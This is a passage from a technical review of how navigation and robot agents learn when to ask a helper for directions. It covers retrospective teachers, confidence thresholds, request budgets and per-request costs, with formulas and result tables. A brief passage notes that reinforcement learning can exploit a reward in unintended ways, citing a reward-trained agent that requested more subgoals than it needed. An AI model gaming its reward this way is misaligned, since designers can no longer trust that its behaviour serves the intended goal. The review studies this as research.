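Nguyen and Daumé relied much more heavily on the map. Their teacher checks three conditions:

- **Lost:** the agent will not get any closer to its target during the rest of the run.
- **Uncertain and wrong:** the agent has no clear favourite among its moves, and the move it rates highest is not the one the navigation teacher would make.
- **Never asked here:** the agent has not already requested help at this location.

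The teacher recommends asking for help if the agent is lost, or if it is both uncertain and wrong, provided that it has never asked at its current location. The last condition makes sense because a HANNA helper chooses its route based on the location and the goal, so asking again in the same place during the same task brings the same directions.

The uncertainty threshold is close to the one in VNLA. HANNA scales entropy to run from 0 to 1 over 37 possible actions and sets the limit at 0.25. An even split between two moves scores 0.19, and one between three moves scores 0.30. Because the agent's favoured action must also be wrong, hesitating over a correct move does not trigger a request under this condition. A confident mistake can trigger a request only through the "lost" condition.

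Whether the agent is lost depends on moves it has not yet made, so a teacher that labels each step as it happens, as is usual in imitation learning, would have to predict the rest of the run. Nguyen and Daumé instead let the agent finish, and then the teacher labels every step using the whole path. They call this a retrospective teacher.

Suppose an agent's distances from its target on successive steps are 9, 7, 5, 6, 8 and 7 metres. At 9 and 7 metres it is not lost, because it later gets to 5. At 5 metres it is lost, because it never gets any closer, and a request there would have come just before it went wrong. But at 8 metres it is not lost under this definition, because it later reaches 7. An agent wandering well away from its target can therefore count as making progress.

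The paper proves that the retrospective teacher recommends an action that will bring the agent closer to its target under its current navigation policy, whenever such an action exists. If the agent made progress later in the recorded run, doing nothing was enough. If it made none, doing nothing failed, so asking would either have helped or failed too.

This argument works best for steps where the agent did not ask. Where it did ask, the steps recorded afterward already include the effects of the help, so the teacher has no record of what would have happened without it. The proof also covers only progress, and does not show that a request was worth the helper's time or that waiting for the next helper would have been worse.

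HANNA also handles the conflict between teacher and helper differently. While the agent is following a helper's directions, the navigation teacher aims for the place shown in the helper's picture instead of the final goal. The teacher can give a sensible next move even after the agent has left the described path, so it does not need to steer the agent. The agent acts on its own policies throughout training and so gets the practice in recovering from mistakes that VNLA's agent lacked.

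### A loss against repeated mistakes

Lost agents tend to go round in circles. To discourage this, Nguyen and Daumé added a term to the navigation loss:

$$-\log \pi_{\text{nav}}(a^* \mid o) + \alpha \frac{1}{|A^{\otimes}|}\sum_{a \in A^{\otimes}} \log \pi_{\text{nav}}(a \mid o)$$

The first part is the usual imitation loss for the teacher's move $a^*$. The second part falls as the policy gives less probability to the moves in $A^{\otimes}$, the set of wrong moves that the agent has already made at this location while following the same instruction. $\alpha$ sets how much those moves count. If the agent has already turned from the hallway into the bathroom when it should have gone straight on, training lowers the probability of that turn when the agent is back in the hallway.

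To apply this, the agent has to recognize places it has been before without knowing its coordinates. Its network compares the current situation with stored ones and picks out those that are almost identical.

The extra term concerns only movement, but it also reduced repeated requests. In unseen buildings, the share of requests that the agent made at a place it had already visited during the same task fell from 40.17% to 21.10%. In the corrected results that Nguyen and Daumé recommend, this share fell from 39.85% to 10.80%, and the success rate rose from 41.92% to 45.43%.

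The term did not help in seen buildings. On the corrected validation tests for those buildings, success was 86.66% without the term and 86.06% with it, and requests rose from 2.0 to 2.7 per task. The paper suggests that a fairly small network has to give up some of its capacity for memorising buildings to learn the new behaviour.

### Predicting the reasons for asking

The agent also learns to predict why the teacher would recommend a request. A classifier estimates the probability that each of the three conditions holds, and these estimates feed into the decision to ask. Training adds the classifier's average error to the help-request loss:

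$$-\log \pi_{\text{ask}}(a^* \mid o) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left[\rho_i^* \log \hat{\rho}_i + (1-\rho_i^*)\log(1-\hat{\rho}_i)\right]$$

Here $a^*$ is the teacher's decision on whether the agent should ask, $\rho_i^*$ is 1 if condition $i$ held and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{\rho}_i$ is the agent's estimate of $\rho_i^*$. The separate condition labels show whether the agent was doing well or had already asked there, which a "do nothing" label alone does not show.

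On the corrected validation tests in unseen buildings, the classifier cut requests from 8.1 to 4.5 per task, while success barely changed, from 45.72% to 45.39%. In seen buildings, it raised success from 69.51% to 86.06%.

Nguyen and Daumé found the contrast striking and explained it by the same shortage of mistakes that had spoiled the map rules in VNLA. As the agent gets better at navigating its training buildings, the teacher has fewer moments to label as needing help. An agent that navigates those buildings less well sees more such moments, which may prepare it better for unfamiliar buildings.

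The trained agent was cautious in its predictions. It was right 76.9% of the time when it predicted that it was lost, and 86.6% of the time when it predicted that it was uncertain and wrong. But it recognised fewer than half of the cases of each condition. It was even less accurate at noticing that it had already asked at a location. The paper describes this as surprising because the condition looks simple. However, an agent without coordinates has to recognise the place by sight.

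### What the HANNA teacher achieved

The table gives results for unseen buildings, first as published and then with the corrected evaluation.

| Help-request policy | Success, as published | Requests per task | Success, corrected | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 8.10% | 0 | 8.10% | 0 |
| Ask at random | 37.05% | 6.8 | 35.97% | 6.6 |
| Ask every five steps | 34.42% | 7.1 | 33.62% | 7.1 |
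| Learned | 47.45% | 5.8 | 45.43% | 4.4 |

The correction lowers the learned policy's success rate by about two points but makes the policy look more efficient in its requests for help. Its success rate was 9.5 points higher than that of random asking, and it made a third fewer requests.

In seen buildings, the corrected success rates were 86.67% for the learned policy and 86.63% for asking every five steps. The learned policy made 2.7 requests per task and the fixed schedule made 3.5, so the learned policy's only advantage there was that it asked for help less often.

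The comparison is slightly unfair because the agents with simpler help-request policies were trained with half the penalty for repeated mistakes. According to the paper's appendix, their training collapsed under the full penalty. This difference could account for some of the learned policy's lead but probably not most of it, since the learned agent scored only 3.5 points lower with no penalty at all.

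### The limits of copying rules

Imitation learning trains an agent only to match the teacher's decisions about when to ask. If the agent found a better moment to ask than the teacher's rules prescribe, training would correct it as an error. The agent therefore cannot do better than the rules except through lucky mistakes in copying them, and in VNLA it already did almost as well as the rules allow. With the same teacher, more training or a larger network would have gained at most half a point. HANNA has no comparable figure because its teacher has to see the end of a run and so cannot make decisions during it.

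Learning from rewards removes this ceiling, but Nguyen and colleagues preferred imitation. They cite theoretical results that imitation needs fewer examples, and experiments in which it produced safer policies than reinforcement learning, which can exploit a reward in unintended ways. Their worry about exploitation was reasonable, given that an agent Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé later trained with rewards requested more subgoals than it needed.

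The need for a map is a more practical limit. The map comes with the simulator, but in a real home someone would have to survey the building and record the location of every possible target before the teacher could compute whether the robot was lost. In HANNA, every recommendation to ask requires the map, because both "lost" and "uncertain and wrong" depend on knowing the correct route.

VNLA also uses the map in a small way when the agent moves. When the next viewpoint on the shortest path is near the centre of the agent's view, "forward" takes the agent there, even if another viewpoint is closer to the centre. Nguyen and colleagues defined the action this way so that the teacher would never lead the agent off the path, and the definition also applies during testing. This makes the task somewhat easier than it sounds, but it does not explain the differences between the five help-request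 policies, because all of them benefit from it.

### Labels without a map

Systems from 2025 and 2026 that still learn to ask from labelled examples tend to get their labels from people or from the outcome of a run. In the original DialNav experiments, Han and colleagues added a component to the navigation network and trained it on the moments when people had asked questions. They compared it with asking at fixed intervals and with asking whenever the agent's confidence in its next move fell below a threshold. As the agent asked more questions, success rose until about three questions with the learned component and about four with the threshold, then levelled off. When the agent asked at fixed intervals, the number of questions had little effect on success.

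Human examples remove the need for a teacher with a map, but they bring back the original difficulty because they record when a person was lost, while the agent needs to know when its own policy is about to fail. They are also scarce, with fewer than two exchanges on a route of about 26 viewpoints. In the 2026 follow-up, Han and colleagues dropped the learned component and had their agent ask whenever its confidence was below 0.9.

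*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) takes its labels from the robot's own behaviour. The robot is an arm in a toy kitchen that does tasks such as lifting a carrot or putting a pot in the sink. A model called π0-FAST generates the arm's movements as a sequence of small coded units, each with a probability. A separate, much smaller network uses several measures of uncertainty for each unit to decide whether the arm should carry on or ask for help.

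The team trained this network in two ways. In the first, an annotator marked each step in the recorded runs where the robot's planned action did nothing to advance the task. In the second, the training data showed only whether each run had succeeded or failed. The network learned to identify the steps where the robot needed help, on the assumption that a failed run contains at least one such step and a successful run contains none.

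| | Trained on step labels | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps needing help that it detected | 78% | 19% |
| Share of its requests that were justified | 80% | 85% |
| Average step of the first request in a failed run | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Requests per successful run | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The robot asked early and sometimes unnecessarily when it learned from step labels, but rarely and late when it learned from outcomes alone. HANNA's teacher also works only after the run ends, but it has the agent's distance from the target at every step, so it can identify where the run went wrong. An outcome alone doesn't show this. The annotator's labels can stand in for the missing map, but they are laborious to produce. They are also subjective, as Karli and colleagues acknowledge, because people can disagree about what counts as progress. The tests measured when the robot asked and whether its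 requests matched the labels, not how many failed runs a person's help would have saved.

Other recent work uses the map differently. In *VL-LN Bench*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues trained a vision-language model on a mix of navigation data that includes interactive tasks. According to *SAIN* (2026), the benchmark includes a simulated helper that knows the whole house and a large training set containing dialogue. The helper answers questions about where to look and which object the person meant.

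Sheng and colleagues give the reference route only to the simulated helper, and no teacher labels when the agent should ask. EVOLIFE decides when to ask based on its goal, current view and past experience.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, depart furthest from the VNLA setup. In their benchmark, the agent must learn during training when to hand over control to an expert it won't meet until testing, when the environment has also changed.

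## Confidence thresholds and a learned ask action

The confusion rule in VNLA used only the agent's own probabilities and needed no map. In *Just Ask*, Chi and colleagues compared a similar confidence rule with a policy that learns from rewards when to ask. Their agent follows Room-to-Room instructions and can ask only one question, in effect "What should I do next?" A simulated shortest-path oracle answers with the next correct move.

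### The two triggers

The first trigger, which the team calls model confusion, looks at the agent's two most probable actions. If their probabilities are $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$, the agent asks when

$$p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} < \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the designer picks. The navigation policy needs no extra training, so the trigger can go straight onto an existing agent, and the designer can change the threshold at any time.

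Unlike the entropy rule in VNLA, this rule makes the agent ask at any threshold when it is split evenly between two moves, because the gap is then zero. That suits route following, where the difficulty is often a choice between two doorways. In one of the team's examples, the instruction is to stop just before the bed, but two bedrooms lie ahead.

The second trigger, which the team calls action space augmentation, is an ask action. The network scores both the moves and the ask action using its hidden state, a running summary of the instruction, the images and the agent's past actions. It then converts all the scores into probabilities. An agent that picks "ask" stays where it is, is told the correct next move and receives a penalty for asking.

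This agent learns by advantage actor-critic, a form of reinforcement learning. Part of the network, the critic, estimates future reward, and training makes an action more probable if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated.

### One step through both

Suppose the agent is standing in front of the two bedrooms and the right-hand one is correct. The probabilities below are invented.

| Action | Agent with a threshold | Agent with an ask action |
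|---|---|---|
| Enter the left bedroom | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Enter the right bedroom | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Go back down the hallway | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Stop | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Ask | | 0.39 |

For the first agent, the gap between the top two actions is 0.12. It does not ask with a threshold of 0.1 and walks into the wrong bedroom, but if the threshold is 0.2, it asks and goes into the right one.

The second agent asks because that is its most probable action, and it goes right on the next step. Its decision to ask doesn't depend on the gap in probability between the two bedrooms. If similar situations had often ended badly in training, it could also ask while strongly preferring the left bedroom to every other move. An agent that uses a threshold can't do that, because a strong preference means a wide gap.

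### Rewards for arriving and for staying on the route

The agent receives +2 for success or −2 for failure at the end of a task. Each request for help subtracts a fixed penalty, and the team trained separate agents with penalties from 0.1 to 0.5. The penalty determines how much a request must improve the agent's prospects to be worth making.

A reward that arrives only at the end gives little indication of which moves were good, so Chi and colleagues added two terms that apply at every step. This is known as reward shaping. The first term is distance shaping:

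$$\text{DIS}_t = d(v_t, v_n) - d(v_{t+1}, v_n)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two viewpoints, $v_t$ is where the agent stands, $v_{t+1}$ is where it goes next and $v_n$ is the goal. The term is positive when the agent gets closer to the goal. The second term, deviation shaping, is the team's own addition:

$$\text{DEV}_t = -d(v_{t+1}, v_{gt})$$

Here $v_{gt}$ is the viewpoint on the described route nearest to $v_t$. While the agent is on the route, $v_{gt}$ is its current viewpoint, so the term deducts the length of its step in any direction. After a wrong turn, the deduction grows. If the agent is 4 metres off the route and walks 2 metres further away, it loses 6. The agent therefore does better to return to the route than to cut across the building towards the goal.

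The critic learns to predict the sum

$$\text{DIS}_t + \text{DEV}_t + r_{\text{ask}} + G_t$$

where $r_{\text{ask}}$ is negative if the agent asks and zero if it does not, and $G_t$ is the discounted total of the rewards that follow.

Without deviation shaping, the agent asked at every step. The team reasons that an agent that keeps to the described route meets fewer ambiguous situations and so needs to ask less often. The size of the rewards probably contributed too. Distance shaping rewards the agent for approaching a goal it can't see, and the helper always knows which move brings it closer. If distances are in metres, a typical correct step earns about 2 points, many times the smallest penalty for asking. Deviation shaping rewards the agent for following the instruction, which it can learn to do with the information it already has.

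### Results in unseen buildings

Without asking, the agent succeeded in 47.1% of tasks in unseen buildings. The ask rate in the table is the share of all actions (moves and requests) that were requests.

| Trigger | Success rate | Questions per task | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.1 | 56.2% | 0.56 | 10.3% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 63.3% | 0.96 | 16.4% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 69.5% | 1.33 | 21.4% |
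| Threshold 0.4 | 75.6% | 1.68 | 25.5% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 80.7% | 1.99 | 28.7% |
| Penalty 0.5 | 49.4% | 0.15 | 3.0% |
| Penalty 0.4 | 59.8% | 0.85 | 13.9% |
| Penalty 0.3 | 67.6% | 1.41 | 20.6% |
| Penalty 0.2 | 71.0% | 1.59 | 21.8% |
| Penalty 0.1 | 73.2% | 1.92 | 25.9% |

The routes are short, so a few questions cover much of the way. At a threshold of 0.5, the agent made 4.92 moves per task and asked 1.99 questions, so the helper supplied about two of every five moves. The 80.7% success rate is therefore partly due to the helper.

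Chi and colleagues found that the two triggers had roughly the same success at the same ask rate. For example, a threshold of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.2 both gave an ask rate of nearly 22%, with success rates of 69.5% and 71.0% respectively.

A simple confidence threshold performs about as well as a policy trained to decide when to ask, because it misses few of the moments when asking would help. Both agents receive the same help, a single correct move, so a request is useful only where the agent would otherwise have gone wrong. Both also base the decision on the same hidden state. When an instruction could refer to either of two doorways, the uncertainty tends to show up as two similar probabilities, which the threshold detects.

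At the same ask rate, most of the learned agents asked more questions per task than the threshold agents because they walked further. Learned agents with penalties of 0.1 to 0.3 made about 5.5 moves per task, compared with 4.9 for the threshold agents. The team suggests that learning to ask during training also taught them to explore. In unseen buildings, the threshold did slightly better with fewer questions, reaching 75.6% with 1.68 questions per task, while the best learned agent reached 73.2% with 1.92.

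The order was reversed in seen buildings, where the learned agent with a penalty of 0.1 succeeded in 79.0% of tasks with 1.25 questions, and the threshold agent succeeded in 75.9% with 1.34. The learned agent seems to have learned when to ask in its training buildings, but some of that knowledge did not carry over to new ones.

The threshold is also easier to adjust, since changing the penalty means training another agent. But the learned policy coped better when the helper sometimes gave wrong answers.

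### The confidence gap in other tasks

*DialFRED* (Gao, Gao et al., 2022) used the same trigger for household tasks adapted from ALFRED, such as fetching a knife from a table. The agent can ask where an object is, what it looks like or which way to turn, and it asks if the gap falls below 0.5 at any point in its predicted sequence of actions. In unseen rooms, it succeeded in 18.3% of tasks without questions and 29.5% with the trigger, asking 0.52 questions per task. With a questioner trained by reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 33.6% and asked 0.71 questions per task.

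That comparison is unfair to the trigger, because the program picked its questions at random, while the learned questioner chose what to ask as well as when. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues let the learned questioner choose the question and used the confidence gap to decide when to ask. Success was 33.0% with only 0.31 questions per task. The gap was a good guide to when to ask, and most of the earlier shortfall probably came from asking the wrong questions.

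The gap did less well in object finding, where Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022), in *Ask4Help*, compared it with a separate request policy trained by reinforcement learning. They object to the ask action because it requires retraining the whole agent and extra reward shaping to prevent degenerate behaviour. They left an existing navigation agent unchanged and trained a small network that uses the agent's hidden state to decide at each step whether the agent or an expert should act. This raised success from 52% to 86%, with the expert taking 13% of the steps. Their plot of success against the expert's share of steps labels the learned policy's advantage "24% Less Help".

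The learned policy had this advantage even though its navigation agent had trained on only 75% of the training scenes, while the agents that used the confidence gap or asked at random had trained on all of them. The task may explain why learning helped more here than in *Just Ask*. An agent following a route instruction comes to particular forks, where low confidence is a useful warning. An agent looking for a spray bottle has no route to follow and can circle the same room while confident in every turn. The request network has a memory, so it could learn to recognise this, whereas the confidence gap reflects only the current choice.

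*ELBA* (2023) adds a second check to the threshold. Its agent measures confusion by entropy or by the size of the network's gradients, which are the adjustments training would make to the network. When confusion exceeds the threshold, the agent generates possible questions with likely answers, and it asks only if an answer would make it less confused.

### Using the answers as training data

An answer corrects one move, but the agent can also learn from completed runs how to navigate a building without help. To test this, Chi and colleagues split the 2,349 instructions for unseen buildings into 1,500 for practice and 849 for testing. The learned agent with a penalty of 0.1 carried out the practice tasks, asking for help as it went. The team then trained it further on these runs and tested it in the same buildings without letting it ask questions.

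When the practice and test routes were different, the agent succeeded in 55.4% of the test tasks, compared with 50.4% for an earlier method that practised on the same number of routes. The earlier method uses one program to sample routes through the building and another to write instructions for them, without human involvement. When the further training used imitation without rewards, the new method's advantage shrank from 5 to 3.1 percentage points (51.4% against 48.3%).

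Success rose to 64.9% when the team split the instructions randomly between training and testing, so that some test routes had already appeared in training with different wording. This is perhaps closer to how a robot would be used in a real home, where people keep sending it to the same places.

At the agent's average of 1.92 questions per task, 1,500 tasks would need about 2,900 answers, or roughly 260 for each of the 11 buildings. People would also have to give the instructions. This is more work than the team suggests when it says people would answer a few simple questions. A household might do that much over months of use, but it is a lot to ask before the robot navigates well.

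### Confident mistakes

An agent may not need help even when its top two actions have similar probabilities. If it can walk round either side of a table, the two moves may be equally probable and equally good. Overconfidence is a worse error, because an agent that assigns a high probability to a wrong move will not ask for help.

Chi and colleagues' results suggest that agents make confident mistakes more often in unfamiliar buildings. Without help, their agent succeeded in 55.1% of tasks in seen buildings and 47.1% in unseen ones, so it made serious mistakes more often in the unseen buildings. Yet with a threshold of 0.5, it asked 1.95 questions per task in seen buildings and 1.99 in unseen ones. With a threshold of 0.1, it asked 0.58 and 0.56. Since the agent hesitated no more often in unseen buildings, many of the additional mistakes were probably confident ones.

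The agent with the learned ask action did ask more often in unseen buildings than in seen ones. Its questions per task rose from 1.25 to 1.92 with a penalty of 0.1, and from 0.74 to 1.41 with a penalty of 0.3. The hidden state therefore seems to contain some sign of trouble that the gap does not capture, even if the agent did not always ask at the best moments.

The underlying problem is calibration. A policy is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the moves to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are correct. *ENCP* (2026), a paper on route following, notes that neural networks can be overconfident and that their uncertainty estimates often get worse when the surroundings differ from the training data. A raw threshold therefore doesn't guarantee any particular error rate, so later methods set the threshold using held-out examples. Confident errors also compound, because a wrong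 turn changes what the agent sees next.

More capable models have not removed the problem. *CPNav* (2026) describes object-finding agents that go astray because their vision-language models give overconfident scores to paths the agents can't take. *Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Pre-trained Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning Policies* (2024) reports that robot-arm policies are poorly calibrated when applied to a particular task. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also found miscalibration in models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. They propose two lightweight corrections: averaging the model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction, and rescaling its confidence separately for each part of the action.

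Choosing a threshold is even harder when no expert is available during training. In *YRC-Bench*, the journal version of *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) simulate the handover, using the trained agent as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy as the agent. They then use the threshold that works best for this pair in the real test. In small grid mazes, confidence thresholds sometimes came close to a reference policy trained with access to both the expert and the test environment. In five robot-arm tasks with unfamiliar objects, none of the triggers did. The smallest gap was in packing pairs of objects into boxes, with a score of 0.73 against 0.83 for the weakest version of the reference policy. In the other four tasks, that version led by at least 20.9%. Choosing the threshold under the true test conditions barely helped in the mazes or the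 robot-arm tasks, so a better-chosen threshold would not have closed the gap.

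## Fixed request budgets and costs per request

A confidence threshold sets how sure an agent must be before it acts alone, but someone still has to decide how much of the helper's time a task is worth. Researchers do this by capping the number of requests or penalizing the agent for each one.

### Two versions of the problem

Let $S$ be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $N$ be the number of requests it makes during the task. With a request budget of $B$, the agent needs the policy $\pi$ that solves

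$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[S] \quad \text{subject to } N \le B \text{ in every task}$$

With a request cost of $c$, it needs the one that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[S] - c\,\mathbb{E}[N]$$

Nguyen and colleagues capped the number of requests in VNLA, so the agent only has to maximise success. They point out that a cap still implies an exchange rate between success and requests, which users set indirectly when they choose $B$.

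A looser kind of budget limits only the average number of requests per task, so that $\mathbb{E}[N] \le B$. With an average budget of two, the agent can make six requests in a hard task if it makes none in two easy ones.

### When a price matches an average budget

A price and an average budget are closely related through a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for turning a limit into a charge. Instead of forbidding the agent to exceed the average, the designer subtracts $\lambda$ for every request above it:

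$$\mathbb{E}[S] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[N] - B)$$

The term $\lambda B$ is the same for every policy, so for a given $\lambda$ this is the price problem with $c = \lambda$.

Suppose the best policy under some fixed penalty per request makes two requests per task on average. No policy that averages two or fewer requests can succeed more often, because it would have scored higher under the same penalty. The best policy for any penalty is therefore also the best policy for some average budget.

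The reverse is true only if the agent can switch policies between tasks. In this invented example, one request helps little, but two help a lot.

| Requests per task | Success | Score at a price of 0.10 | Score at a price of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The agent does best with two requests when the penalty per request is below 0.15, and with none when it is above 0.15. Making exactly one request is not the best choice at any penalty. If the budget is an average of one request per task, the agent should make two requests in half of its tasks and none in the other half, which gives a success rate of 55%. With a hard cap of one request per task, its best success rate is 45%.

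### Why a cap per task is different

Under a cap, asking now means having one request fewer later. Let $A(b)$ be the agent's chance of success if it asks now and has $b$ requests left afterwards, and $M(b)$ its chance if it moves without asking and has $b$ left. Both also depend on where the agent is and how many steps remain. An agent holding $b$ requests should ask when $A(b-1) > M(b)$, or equivalently when

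$$A(b-1) - M(b-1) \; > \; M(b) - M(b-1)$$

The left side is what the answer adds, and the right side is the value of keeping the request. That value works like a cost per request, but it changes during the task. It can be high when the agent has one request and twenty steps left, and it falls to zero by the end.

The agent therefore has to keep track of its budget. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) describes this for a program that answers questions by searching the web at most $B$ times. The program's state is $s_t = (h_t, b_t)$, where $h_t$ is everything it has gathered so far and $b_t$ is the number of searches left. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, use a similar counter and remove the ask action when it reaches zero.

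VNLA's rule about leftover requests follows from the inequality. The agent can ask at most once per step, so if it has as many requests left as steps, using one now still leaves enough to ask at every later step. Saving the request therefore has zero value, and the teacher recommends asking.

The rule applies rather late, though. Each answer covers four moves, so an agent with two requests and eight steps left could already get directions for the rest of the task. But the rule doesn't apply until two steps remain, when at least half of each answer describes moves the agent has no time to make. The help-request policy also has to estimate when the rule applies, because its inputs include the number of requests left but not the number of steps left.

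In a run that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, the agent made more than half of its requests in the first 20% of its steps, so it probably had few left at the end.

In seen buildings, an agent that used its whole request budget at the start ended in the right type of room in 59.64% of tasks, compared with 54.61% for one that asked at random steps, although it found the object less often. The team thinks early requests helped it reach the right rooms because it had visited many of them during training to find other things, so a few correct moves at the start put it on a path it remembered.

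A tight cap can also limit how much an agent gains from help. Asmar and Kochenderfer tested agents in a grid game where they chase a moving target and can ask for a suggested move. With a fairly reliable helper and no cap, an agent that learned how much to trust the suggestions asked about three times per chase and caught the target in 22 steps instead of 35. When the agents could ask only once per chase, they did only modestly better than an agent without help.

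### How VNLA sets its budget

VNLA gives longer tasks more requests. Let $T$ be the number of steps allowed and $k$ the number of moves that each answer describes. If no two answers overlap, $B$ requests provide directions for $Bk$ steps, which is a share $\tau$ of the task:

$$\tau = \frac{Bk}{T}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B = \frac{T\tau}{k}$$

Nguyen and colleagues set $\tau = 0.4$ and $k = 4$, so a task with 22 steps has a budget of $22 \times 0.4 / 4 = 2.2$ requests. An agent can't make a fifth of a request, so the program rounds the budget up to 3 with a probability equal to the fractional part, 0.2, and down to 2 otherwise. The average budget for such tasks is therefore still 2.2.

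Random rounding keeps comparisons fair between helpers who give longer and shorter answers. If the program always rounded down, a helper describing four moves at a time could cover 8 of the 22 steps. A helper describing five moves could cover only 5, because its budget of 1.76 requests would be rounded down to one. With random rounding, both cover 40% of the steps on average.

The number of steps, $T$, is also an estimate. In training, it is the average number of actions on the shortest routes to the possible goals. In testing, it is a slightly generous estimate of the average length of training tasks between the same types of room, such as bedroom to kitchen, so that the agent can't learn the length of its route from its request budget. This estimate is capped at 25 steps, which limits the budget to 2.5 requests before rounding.

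This kind of budget depends on the route's length rather than its difficulty. A short route through confusing rooms gets fewer requests than a long one down an obvious corridor, even if the agent needs help only on the short route.

### What a request has to achieve to be worth its price

With a price, the designer can work out how useful a request has to be. Suppose the agent receives $R_+$ for success and $R_-$ for failure, and asking raises its chance of success by $\Delta$. Its expected reward at the end rises by $\Delta(R_+ - R_-)$, so a request is worth making when

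$$\Delta > \frac{c}{R_+ - R_-}$$

In *Just Ask*, the agent received a reward of 2 for success and −2 for failure, a difference of 4, so a request with a penalty of 0.1 is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. A penalty of 0.5 requires an increase of more than 12.5 points. These thresholds are approximate because they ignore discounting and the other rewards the agent received at every step.

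For DialFRED, Gao and colleagues set a reward of 1 for completing the task and a penalty of 0.05 per question, or 0.1 if the question was invalid. If failure earns nothing, a valid question is worth asking when it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Each step has a penalty of 0.01, so a valid question is also worth asking if it saves more than five steps.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can't continue until it has a missing piece of information, which it can search for or request from a person. Under the best policy, the agent counts only its failed searches and asks once they reach a certain number. If the fee for asking is small, it should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits for the answer. If the fee is very large, it should keep searching past the point where an agent that had already asked would stop searching, because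 finding the answer would still avoid the fee.

A penalty for asking can also stop an agent from finding out that its helper is good. In a second grid game, Asmar and Kochenderfer deducted 1 point per request, the same as for using the agent's own sensor. An agent that assumed the helper was reliable asked 2.65 times per round when the helper was excellent, and scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 without help. With a helper that answered at random, it scored 3.2. Agents that started out unsure of the helper's quality never asked, however good the helper was. Asmar and Kochenderfer consider this rational, and it may be, given the agents' initial beliefs, but an agent that never asks cannot correct those beliefs.

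### When moving has a price too

In the study with three kinds of request, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé penalized the agent 0.01 for each request and each move, and 1 for every link on the navigation graph that still separated it from the goal when it stopped. A request was therefore worth making if it brought the agent's expected stopping point just a hundredth of a link closer to the goal.

The team then varied all of these charges together, from well below 0.1 to 0.5. Success rose as the charges fell, most in unseen buildings and least in familiar buildings with a new starting room. The agent also made more moves and requested more subgoals, but its requests about the place and the goal hardly changed. Subgoals were the most useful kind of help in unseen buildings, which would explain why success rose most there.

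At 0.5, the policy collapsed. The agent stopped on its first step and failed every task.

Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé conclude that a cost of 0.5 per action is too high for any action to be worthwhile. An agent that navigates perfectly would still do better by moving, since walking to a goal seven links away costs 3.5 and stopping immediately costs 7. But the agent in the main tests took about 16 actions per task, including requests, which would cost 8 in total. The routes were five to ten locations long, so stopping immediately would often have cost less than trying to reach the goal, even if every attempt succeeded.

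The collapse is weak evidence about the effect of request penalties alone. Moves made up about 70% of the agent's actions in the main tests, and directions don't help an agent if the penalty for moving keeps it from walking.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ESearch-R1*, priced each type of action separately. Their agent, built on a small vision-language model, receives instructions such as "find the cup" in AI2-THOR rooms with several cups. Walking costs 1.0 per unit of distance, and checking its memory of what it has already seen costs 0.01. The price of a question rises with the number already asked, $N_{\text{ask}}$:

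$$0.5 \times (1 + 0.2\,N_{\text{ask}})$$

The first question costs 0.5, the second 0.6 and the third 0.7. The increase stands for the user's growing fatigue, and the simulated user also becomes less likely to give a useful answer.

The agent first learned from 800 example solutions and then practised with these costs. Practice raised success only from 59.2% to 61.5% but cut the average cost of a successful task from 2.3 to 1.6. The agent checked its memory more often and walked less. A model more than four times the size, which the team prompted but did not train, succeeded about as often (60.0%) at a cost of 3.3. When Zhou and colleagues varied the costs of walking and asking, their agent still had a lower cost than the others in every setting.

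The average cost can be misleading because it covers only successful tasks. A version that couldn't ask questions had the lowest average cost, 1.0, but succeeded in only 10.5% of tasks.

The rewards are also odd, because the agent would have scored higher by giving up immediately than by completing a typical task. Success earned 1.0 and failure −0.1, but a typical successful task scored 1.0 − 1.6, or −0.6. The agent probably didn't learn to give up because it first learned from good examples, and the training method then penalised it for moving far from that behaviour. An agent trained from scratch might have collapsed like the one in the previous experiment.

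*CAVEN* (2023) describes a penalty that is closer to a cap. Its agent finds the source of a sound and can ask for directions. The penalty grows steadily up to a set number of requests and then climbs steeply towards a maximum. Asking too frequently adds a further penalty. The agent can still exceed the limit, but the benefit rarely outweighs the penalty.

### Asking from uncertainty instead of a price

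An agent trained with a penalty for each request has to make many requests to learn what one is worth. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces HULA to avoid this. HULA trains the agent without a helper and has it estimate how much its results vary when it starts from a given situation. Once in use, the agent asks for help where the variation is large.

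The quantity that varies is the return $R$, the discounted total of the rewards still to come. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2$$

Many reinforcement learning methods already estimate $\mathbb{E}[R]$ for each situation $s$ and action $a$, usually written $Q(s,a)$. HULA adds an estimate of $\mathbb{E}[R^2]$, written $M(s,a)$. The return is the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted return from the next step, so squaring it gives a target that the agent can compute one step at a time:

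$$M(s,a) \leftarrow r^2 + 2\gamma\, r\, Q(s',a') + \gamma^2 M(s',a')$$

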